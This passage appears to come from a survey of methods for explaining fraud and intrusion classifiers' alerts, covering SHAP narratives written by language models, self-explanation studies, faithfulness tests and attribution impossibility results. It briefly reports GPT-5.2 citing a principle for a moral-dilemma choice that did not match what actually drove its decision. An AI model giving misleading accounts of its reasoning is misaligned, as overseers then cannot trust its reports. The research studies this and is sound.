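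Ndichu and colleagues recommend evaluating language-model aids in security centres by how often they invent facts, how much they change investigation time, how well they resist instructions hidden in their input, and how heavy the analyst's workload is. None of these measures directly tests whether a reason correctly identifies what set off the detector. They also found that only a small share of the studies they surveyed, which covered all kinds of alert screening, included evidence from working centres.

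### Turning attributions into prose

A language model can give a better account of the classifier if it also receives test results. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The system looks for money mules, customers whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. A classifier made of decision trees scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them.

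For each alert, the system calculates SHAP values and gives a language model the ten features with the largest SHAP values, along with each feature's own value and whether it raised or lowered the score. The system instructs the model to cite only these features, avoid speculation and name the features behind each warning sign. Experts rate the resulting texts from time to time.

Analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed, compared with 61% under the bank's earlier system of fixed rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. If analysts reviewed all of them, they confirmed about 269 mules a month instead of 129. The improvement is large, but the bank had also introduced a new classifier, so the figures don't show how much the written explanations contributed. Analysts also read the explanations before deciding, so persuasive text could itself have led to some of the confirmations.

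Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed an automatic way to grade such texts. One language model writes about the four features with the largest SHAP values. Another reads the text and extracts each feature's position in the order of importance, its direction and any value the text gives for it. A program compares these with the original table to produce three scores:

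- **Rank accuracy** is the share of features that the text puts in the right position.
- **Sign accuracy** is the share for which it correctly says whether they raised or lowered the score.
- **Value accuracy** is the share of stated values that are correct.

Suppose a payment at the invented bank has these SHAP values:

| Feature | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Spending abroad | $1,900 | +0.60 |
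| Purchases that day | 6 | +0.20 |
| Age of account | 12 years | +0.15 |
| Days since change of address | 3 | −0.06 |

The language model writes: "The main reason is $1,900 of spending abroad, followed by an unusual number of purchases. A recent change of address also raised the risk. The account is 12 years old, which lowered it slightly." Both stated values are correct, so value accuracy is 100%. But the text puts the last two of the four features in the wrong order and gives both the wrong direction, so rank accuracy and sign accuracy are both 50%.

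*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) raises the possibility that language models flip the sign of SHAP values that seem counterintuitive. At the bank, this would make the explanation sound more sensible but hide that the classifier treats old accounts as riskier, which a developer would want to investigate. An explanation can also cite facts that the classifier never received. In the same paper, the researchers trained their classifier without protected attributes, such as a person's sex, so any mention of one in an explanation came from the language model.

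Scores from different studies are not always comparable. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), in which several language-model agents revise a text over several rounds, uses the same three measures but counts an unstated value as correct. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave unstated values out. If the text above had given the account's age as two years, its value accuracy would be 50% with unstated values left out and 75% with them counted as correct.

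Even a perfect score shows only that the text agrees with the SHAP table, so an accurate text can't tell the analyst whether an alert needed both of two features or only one. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues say that they assume the table is correct. They also ask the language model to suggest why each feature might have mattered, which adds claims that the table can't confirm. In the example above, the model might add that thieves often change the address on an account they have taken over. A recent change of address may be good evidence of fraud, but the classifier lowered its score because of it.

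To check these added claims, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model is to produce a given string of words:

PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the language model assigns to each of the N words or word fragments in turn. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". Perplexity may help to catch absurd claims about the world, but it is lower for claims that sound familiar. A correct statement about a strange classifier, such as "old accounts raise the score", could therefore have a higher perplexity than a false one.

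A fixed template avoids some of these errors because the program fills in "raised" or "lowered" directly from the table, regardless of which sounds more sensible. *ChequeMark* (2026), a system for detecting fraud in after-hours business deposits, instead uses a language model, which can adapt its phrasing to each pattern of fraud. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) warns that explanations written by language models may be plausible without being faithful to the underlying model. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) uses a language model to reason about fraud scores and deterministic checks to verify the result. It also notes that explanations built on SHAP values for single cases may omit patterns across the whole model and relevant facts about the transaction.

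### Training a model to describe internal states

If the classifier is a neural network, a language model can in principle read its internal states. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models rather than fraud classifiers in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They kept one model fixed as the target and trained other models, including a copy of the target, to explain it. They wanted to know whether the copy would explain the target better than a different model.

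One task was to describe internal features, which are directions in the target's internal values that respond to particular kinds of text. The explainer received a direction in place of a word and had to describe the text that activated it. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, the trained copy of the target scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions, while an untrained copy scored 40.1. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another family, scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 at best.

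The advantage did not depend on being the same model, since Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, scored 77.0. Explainers generally gave better descriptions the more closely their internal values resembled the target's. The reference descriptions were also imperfect. When Li and colleagues examined 100 outputs with a score of zero, they attributed only about 27 to the explainer alone.

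In another task, the researchers replaced some of the target's internal values with values from a different sentence, and the explainer had to predict how the output would change. When the target was Qwen3-8B, a trained copy of it was completely right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, its copy was right 48.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for Qwen3-8B.

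The remaining task, in which the explainer saw only text, is the closest to explaining an alert. The target answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers trained the explainers on 12,642 examples of what had actually happened.

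| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Completely correct | Score for predicting whether the answer changes (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 |

A copy of the target has an advantage in explaining it, because the copy processes the question much as the target does. The gap was smaller when Llama-3.1-8B was the target: its own copy scored 63.8% and Qwen3-8B scored 56.7%. Training made a much larger difference. A different model trained on examples of Qwen3-8B's behaviour explained that behaviour far better than Qwen3-8B did without such training.

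### What the comparison implies for outside observers

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison without training any explainers. They asked 18 language models to make and explain yes-or-no decisions, mostly based on short descriptions of people, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Five other language models then predicted what each model would decide about a similar case from the same dataset, with and without the explanation. There were 7,000 pairs of cases, and the two cases in each pair differed in at most two features.

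They measured how much of the possible improvement each explanation delivered:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is 9/30, or 30%. An explanation that makes the predictions worse has a negative NSG.

To test for self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations were consistently better, but not by much:

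| Model family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The substitutes delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain, even though they knew only the case and the decision. This seems to conflict with the example of the holiday payment. It probably happened because these language models learned from similar text and judge heart disease or income by similar criteria, so one can often explain another's decisions. A fraud classifier trained on one bank's records may have learned to flag a particular terminal or chain of petrol stations, and a language model's training would not reveal that.

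Both studies suggest that an outside observer, even a more capable one, misses something that a model can express about itself. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites a finding that language models predict their own sampling temperature, a setting for how random their output is, no better than they predict other models' temperatures. This suggests that some apparent self-knowledge may be general reasoning about how such models behave.

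Neither comparison shows that outside observers are useless. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that external methods can't replicate, but their substitute explainers could not send the target altered cases. An observer that can send them doesn't have to guess. In the hint task, it could remove the hint and rerun the model, which is how Li and colleagues obtained the correct answers. Li and colleagues also say that people should check such explanations against more rigorous tests when the stakes are high.

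Many classifiers also can't offer the advantage of self-explanation. The bank's 500 decision trees can't produce text, and no language model has internal states that resemble them. The bank therefore has to choose between outside observers, and the results of new queries to the classifier are likely to matter more than which language model describes them.

### Classifiers that write their own reasons

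Some classifiers are language models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, takes a written policy and a piece of content, then judges whether the content breaks the policy and gives its reasons. It isn't a separate observer, because the same system produces both the verdict and the reasons. MYCIN also explained its own conclusions, but it printed rules it had actually run. A language model's rationale is more generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what determined the verdict.

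The results from Mayne and colleagues give some idea of how far to trust such rationales, although they did not test gpt-oss-safeguard. For all 18 models, explanations improved predictions of the model's behaviour, with an NSG of between 11.0% and 36.5%. The researchers found the same when they used the models' step-by-step reasoning instead of the explanations written for users. Larger models did better in some families, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models. The average NSG also differed by type of decision, at 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

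Some explanations were worse than no explanation. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predicting models to the wrong answer. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the small Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue towards four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

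A content classifier could fail in the same way by citing a clause of its policy when the verdict depended on who wrote the message. Earlier work that Li and colleagues built on found that models' step-by-step reasoning could omit a hint that had determined the answer. In the income task, misleading explanations were most associated with education and occupation, while race, sex and age made little difference. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, so such omissions need not be attempts to conceal bias.

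The tests by Mayne and colleagues measured averages, on decisions where the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning. They don't show whether the rationale for a particular verdict is correct. The owner of a classifier can check a rationale by changing the detail it cites and rerunning the classifier. Each version needs several runs, because a language model may give different verdicts on identical input. For Qwen3-32B, this randomness alone would have limited a perfect predictor to an NSG of 77.8%. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had other causes.

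## When a reason is true of the classifier

Researchers have tested observers by changing a detail of the case and rerunning the classifier, by scrambling the classifier, by planting a known cause in it, and by comparing several observers on the same case. These tests measure different qualities, and an observer can do well on one and badly on another.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

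Fidelity is how often a surrogate or rule gives the same output as the classifier. Faithfulness is how accurately a reason identifies what the output depended on. Plausibility is how convincing the reason is to its reader.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confused faithfulness with plausibility. They define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An observer with only query access can't see that process, so it can at most offer a reason faithful to the classifier's behaviour. If the reason cites the spending abroad, the classifier's output should depend on that spending.

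*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a principle of "explanation accuracy", which requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output, the system's process, or both. This is separate from decision accuracy, since a system can correctly explain a wrong decision. Under this principle, a short explanation may leave out detail that only an expert would need.

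Each quality can be high while the others are low. In these invented bank examples, fidelity is the share of the 10,000 cases on which the classifier agrees with a rule that flags every card fitting the reason.

| Reason | Fidelity | Faithfulness | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The card number ends in 417" | 98.9% | Low | Low |
| "Two or more in-person purchases at home", for a card whose alert clears without them | 50.4% | High | Low |
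| "Several purchases in quick succession", for a card whose alert remains when they are spread out | 69.6% | Low | High |

The rule about card numbers flags ten cards that raised no alert and misses all 100 real alerts, but it agrees with the classifier on every other card. Half of all cards have purchases at home, so those purchases make a bad rule, but this alert depended on them. Purchases in quick succession appear in 60 alerts and 3,000 other cases. This alert did not depend on them, even though they sound like fraud.

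Jacovi and Goldberg argue against measuring faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Correct labels don't help either, because they show what the classifier should have done, and an observer also has to explain the classifier's mistakes.

Better decisions by users aren't evidence that explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model only when the highlighted words looked sensible, and they would make better decisions even though every explanation was false. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that someone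 will reoffend.

### Why fidelity misleads when alerts are rare

If the bank judged rules by fidelity alone, it should prefer a rule that never raises an alert (99%) to "over $1,700 spent abroad" (97.72%).

Several measures avoid this by counting alerts separately. Here precision and recall compare each rule with the classifier's alerts, not with actual fraud:

| Rule | Fidelity | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
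|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alert | 99.00% | Undefined | 0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| Card number ends in 417 | 98.90% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 49.9% |
| Over $1,700 spent abroad | 97.72% | 26.1% | 70% | 0.38 | 84.0% |
| Over $1,700 abroad and purchases at home | 99.15% | 56.5% | 65% | 0.60 | 82.2% |

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of alerts that the rule flags and the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. It equals (1 + S)/2, where S is Turner's score, so it ranks rules in the same order as his system does.

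F1 and balanced accuracy rank the last two rules differently. Like Turner's score, balanced accuracy gives little weight to the 198 unflagged cards that satisfy the rule about spending abroad, even though these cards outnumber the 70 alerts. Precision and recall together are therefore more informative than either combined score.

A surrogate fitted around one case has the same problem if nearly all the altered copies of that case raise no alert. LORE avoids this by generating a balanced mix of copies that raise an alert and copies that don't.

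Even a surrogate with excellent precision and recall may give the wrong reason for a particular alert. Phillips and colleagues note that earlier research found an explanation can mimic a black box's predictions and still mislead its users. Testing an explanation's faithfulness requires changing the case, the classifier or the training data.

### Removing the features that a reason names

The most direct test is to remove the features named in a reason and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures of this kind. Comprehensiveness is the effect of removing the named features, and sufficiency is the effect of keeping only those features. With f(x) as the score of the original case and R as the named features:

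Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A good reason has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, which means that the score hardly falls when the classifier sees only R. The customer on holiday, whose alert came from a payment terminal, might produce these results:

| Reason | Original score | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
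|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,900 spent abroad | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Paid through this terminal | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

The bank needs both measures because a test based only on removal would reject both features as reasons if either one is enough to trigger an alert. For a classifier like that, each feature has a comprehensiveness and a sufficiency of 0. For a classifier that needs both features, both measures are 1 for each feature, although SHAP can give the two classifiers identical attributions.

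The result also depends on what replaces the removed features. Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment that gradually deleted an image's most important pixels and recorded how far the classification score fell. But a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the damage itself may lower the score. Another group removed the important pixels and then retrained the classifier on the altered images. The altered images then resembled the training data, but the group was testing a different classifier, which may have learned to use whatever was left. If the bank deleted the dollar amount of foreign spending and retrained, the new classifier could use the amount in foreign currency instead.

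Retraining is also impossible for many observers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often use these explanations because they have no access to the underlying model.

### Four explainers on real intrusion alerts

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) applied such tests to alerts from the security centre at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. An intrusion detector had raised the alerts over 60 days in 2022, and people had labelled groups of them as important or irrelevant. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these labels, and it classified 3,985 of 4,000 test cases correctly.

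They then explained 2,000 of its outputs with LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The last two use the network's internals. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, and DeepLIFT compares the activity of the network's units on those two inputs.

The main test of faithfulness replaced random sets of features with reference values and measured how closely the change in the network's output correlated with the total attribution of the replaced features. A second measure, monotonicity, adds features step by step to check whether their effects match their attributions. Maximum sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes between similar cases, so lower is better.

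| Explainer | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | Maximum sensitivity | Share of analysts' features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 59.6% | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64.5% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 73.7% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78.4% | 0.001 | 0.68 |

DeepLIFT did best on all four measures, but the two measures of faithfulness ranked the other three explainers in opposite orders. Among those three, LIME was the most faithful by one measure and the least faithful by the other.

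The correlations also varied widely between alerts. Integrated Gradients had a mean correlation of 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so its correlation was probably negative for many alerts. Even DeepLIFT had a standard deviation of 0.27.

The last column shows how many of five features the centre's analysts chose were among those an explainer ranked most important. Kalakoti and colleagues call this reliability and treat the overlap as validation of the explainers. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, it measures plausibility. If the network had learned to rely on a feature the analysts had never considered, a faithful explainer would have scored lower for identifying it.

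It is also unclear how far the results apply to a working alert queue. The researchers used equal numbers of important and irrelevant cases, but important alerts are normally rare. Only LIME worked from queries alone. The version of SHAP they used also needs access to the network's internals, and a bank that rents its classifier could not use DeepLIFT.

Low sensitivity isn't evidence of faithfulness either. An observer that gave "unusual activity" as the reason for every alert would be perfectly stable.

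### Scrambling the classifier

A reason that describes a classifier should change when someone breaks the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test methods that produce saliency maps, which are pictures showing which parts of an image affected a neural network's output.

One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new maps with the original. The other test trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on its training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map looked the same for this network as for a properly trained one, it could not explain how the properly trained network connected images with their labels.

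Plain gradients and a method named GradCAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Those maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network. Such a map of a bird looks convincing because it outlines the bird, but the outline comes from the photograph.

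After several layers had been randomized, people could still make out the bird in the Integrated Gradients maps, and the sizes of the attributions were still similar to the original ones. But the signs were scrambled, and a rank correlation that included them fell to about zero almost immediately. An analyst who judged the maps by eye could have mistaken a ruined network's maps for real explanations.

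Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and reports that the maps change considerably as the weights become random.

A bank can run a similar test without changing the classifier's weights. It would reassign the 100 alerts at random among the 10,000 logged cases and run the observer on the altered log. With Turner's method, the score for "over $1,700 spent abroad" would fall from 0.68 to about 0. A language model that is given only the payment record and the word "alert" would fail the test, because it would explain the random alerts just as it explains real ones.

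The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing this test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. Passing is not sufficient, because Turner's observer passes the test on the altered log but still gives the wrong reason for the customer on holiday.

### Planting a known cause

A stricter test is to build a classifier that relies on something known and see whether the observer finds it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. One task was to estimate a patient's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty, so the network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. In other versions, they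 used a striped pattern or blurred the background.

They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of them to the associated class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched. They then compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the signal, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and random ones score close to 0.

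When the hand X-ray contained the tag and the network relied on it, three of the four saliency methods scored between 0.65 and 0.67, and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.81. The methods could therefore find a visible cause. But they also highlighted the tag when the network did not rely on it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the network used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

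An engineer may not know about the tag and may examine only ordinary X-rays. For three of the methods, the maps of these X-rays from a network that relied on the tag differed from those of a normal network, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But an engineer with only one network sees maps of bones and has nothing to compare them with, so the difference would not help.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told some participants about possible false signals and left the others to find out for themselves. These are the median answers for a classifier that relied on a planted signal:

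| Explanation | Participants not told | Participants told |
|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, a saliency method | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which tests concepts chosen by the user | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only the participants who received both a warning and TCAV explanations clearly rejected the faulty classifier. The explanations were more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, but they cite text experiments in which success depended on the task and the planted signal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explainers may be able to detect unknown false signals, and it proposes a common score for comparing explainers.

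The bank could plant a cause by adding an invented terminal code to some fraudulent payments and training a copy of its classifier on them. If the bank rents the classifier, it can instead test the observer on a small program with known triggers. A good result would show that the observer can find that kind of trigger, but the real classifier may have learned a trigger that nobody thought to plant.

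### When observers disagree

Someone who can't run any of these tests may consult a second observer. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed.

They cared most about which features ranked highest, and many also checked the features' order and the direction of their effect. One described a case where one method's explanation counted bankruptcy towards refusing a loan and another's counted it against refusal. Almost none compared the numbers, because a LIME weight and a Shapley value measure different things.

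Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

Feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Other measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or sign. The researchers applied the measures to six explanation methods, eight models and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

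The only comparison of this kind on Falcon, the fraud detector that uses Titan's table of expected scores, comes from its vendor, FICO. FICO explained a sample of high-scoring fraud cases with both its Reason Reporter and LIME. It doesn't state how many cases it used. The two methods gave exactly the same top three reasons in 11% of cases and matched on two of three in 53%. FICO doesn't make clear whether the 53% includes the 11%, so the methods shared at most one of their top three reasons in either 36% or 47% of cases.

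That is still far more agreement than chance would produce. If the two methods each picked three reasons at random from a list of 20, they would match on all three in about 0.1% of cases and on exactly two in about 4.5%.

FICO had experts examine the results and concluded that its own method was better. In one case, LIME gave the customer's PIN decline rate as a reason, although there had been no declines. FICO treats this as a mistake caused by noise in the altered copies. It may be one, but a value of zero can also affect a classifier's score. The experts' judgment shows only that LIME's reason was implausible. To test whether it was also unfaithful, FICO could have changed the decline rate and run Falcon again.

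One method also examines past scores while the other tests small changes to the case, so they could give different reasons for the same payment and both be right. Two observers that agree may share a fault, such as testing the classifier on cards that could not exist.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier itself so that different explainers agree more often. This would give analysts more consistent reasons, but those reasons could still be false. The method also requires changing the classifier, which an outside observer can't do.

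### What attributions cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large family of attribution methods can fail completely at questions people often use them to answer, such as whether a higher value of a feature would raise the classifier's score.

The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score of a set of baseline cases:

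Σ φ(j) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the classifier adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose two classifiers score cards only by the amount spent abroad. Both give a card with $1,900 spent abroad a score of 0.93, and both have an average score of 0.04 over the bank's typical cards. Because the amount is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 0.93 − 0.04 = 0.89 for both classifiers. But near $1,900, the first classifier's score may rise with the amount while the second's falls, and the bank can't tell from the attribution which classifier it has.

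Conversely, two classifiers may be identical for all amounts near $1,900 but have average scores of 0.04 and 0.50 because they score other cards differently. Their attributions for this card are then 0.89 and 0.43, even though any small change to the amount would affect both scores equally.

The general theorem depends on two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around the case, and some baseline cases have values outside the neighbourhood in question.
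2. The set of possible classifiers is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this.

Let sensitivity be the chance that a user detects a certain behaviour when the classifier has it, and specificity the chance that the user correctly reports its absence. Both refer to the worst case among the possible classifiers. For any way of drawing a conclusion from the attributions alone:

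Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the attributions aren't guaranteed to do better than guessing. A positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the score, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trial study whose researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that features had no effect.

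The theorem doesn't cover every observer, because LIME's weights need not be complete and Turner's statements aren't attributions. Its exact assumptions also exclude yes-or-no features such as "new country", which have no continuous neighbourhood, and the bank's 500 decision trees, whose scores move in steps. The example with one feature still works for the trees.

### Replies to the theorem

Jacovi and Goldberg had objected to this style of argument two years earlier. They expected that researchers could always find a counterexample to any explanation method, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They called instead for ways to measure whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

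A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions fail on real classifiers, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether varying that feature would change the output more than varying 80% of the other features would. They found the true answers by varying the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

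SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because both questions concern behaviour near the case. But they also failed in many tests, and every method was close to guessing on images. So these methods can fail even on classifiers that nobody designed to make them fail, though a bank's classifier might behave differently from these networks.

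*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) addresses this by scoring groups of features together. It proves that ordinary attributions can't represent even very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proves a positive result for grouped attributions. For an alert that needs both spending abroad and purchases at home, one score for the pair would avoid dividing the credit between them.

The same work criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering only negative results about standard attributions, without clear suggestions on where to go next. But they do suggest an alternative, which is to choose one precise question and answer it by querying the classifier. They prove how well this works for detecting whether a feature matters, provided the output can't change faster than L times the change in the input. If the feature varies within a distance δ and the user wants to detect a change of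 at least ε in the output, n random queries give:

Sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

This test has a specificity of 1, so it gives no false positives. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and five queries have a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

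The bank's trees don't satisfy the condition, because their scores can jump, so random queries could miss a narrow step. But many questions about an alert need no such guarantee. The bank can choose the test to fit the exact wording of the reason:

| Reason | Test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Without the spending abroad, there would have been no alert" | Replace the spending and rerun the classifier once | The alert remains |
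| "Cards used at this terminal almost always raise an alert" | Keep the terminal and vary the rest of the record | Many versions raise no alert |
| "A larger amount abroad would have raised the score" | Increase the amount in steps | The score stays level or falls |
| "The classifier often flags cards with over $1,700 spent abroad" | Count alerts among such cards in a new log | The share is no higher than for other cards |

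The first of these reasons still doesn't specify what should replace the foreign spending. The card could have no foreign spending, a typical amount, or the same $1,900 spent at home, and the classifier might raise an alert for one version but not another. "If the customer had spent the same $1,900 at home, there would have been no alert" specifies the replacement, so one query to the classifier can show whether it is true.

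## Whether reasons help the people who handle alerts

A reason is useful if it helps the analyst who reads it make more correct decisions, make equally good decisions faster, or get better at noticing when the classifier is wrong. A reason can be true of the classifier without helping in any of these ways.

### How to measure help

Accuracy can be as misleading for analysts as it is for classifiers, since an analyst who dismissed all 100 of the bank's alerts would be right 80% of the time. Suppose that without reasons, an analyst blocks 16 of the 20 fraudulent payments and 24 of the 80 honest ones. With reasons, the analyst blocks 18 fraudulent payments and 40 honest ones. That stops two more frauds but wrongly blocks 16 more payments, and the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent falls from 40% to 31%. The reasons have made the analyst more likely to block payments in general without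 improving the analyst's ability to tell which are fraudulent.

Ratings of trust or satisfaction don't measure help either, because people would give a convincing reason for a false alert a high rating even though it would do harm. In support of the written explanations at OCBC, Zhang and colleagues cite research in which over 90% of non-experts rated such texts as convincing, but this is evidence only that the texts are plausible. Dhanuka and Rastogi designed PROVEX to improve analysts' trust and speed, but they measured how well its explanations preserved the detector's output and how long the explanations took to compute.

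A fair test also needs a comparison group that sees the same alert and score but no reason. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) criticises an earlier study for lacking one. In that study, five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge whether a patient was at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a classifier's prediction and SHAP values than with neither, but they never saw the prediction alone, so the SHAP values may have contributed nothing.

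### Students judging a classifier's alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, compared people's judgments before and after they saw SHAP values. They asked 102 undergraduates to judge whether a classifier was right that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of ten people, the students saw five facts and the classifier's score, then gave an answer. They could change it after seeing the SHAP values.

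The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP values and 61% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. In a separate round, the students reported almost the same mental effort with and without SHAP values.

In a second experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate and doctoral students, used 13 facts about each pupil to judge predictions of maths results. SHAP values again made no significant difference to accuracy, but they changed what participants considered. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 written answers given with SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 given without them. Weerts and colleagues conclude that large SHAP values can draw attention to facts that people would otherwise ignore.

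These were simplified tasks on public data, and the participants did not handle alerts for a living. The records were also short. Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP to save time and effort mainly when a case has too many features to keep in mind, and 13 features may be too few to show this benefit.

### Two experiments with professional fraud analysts

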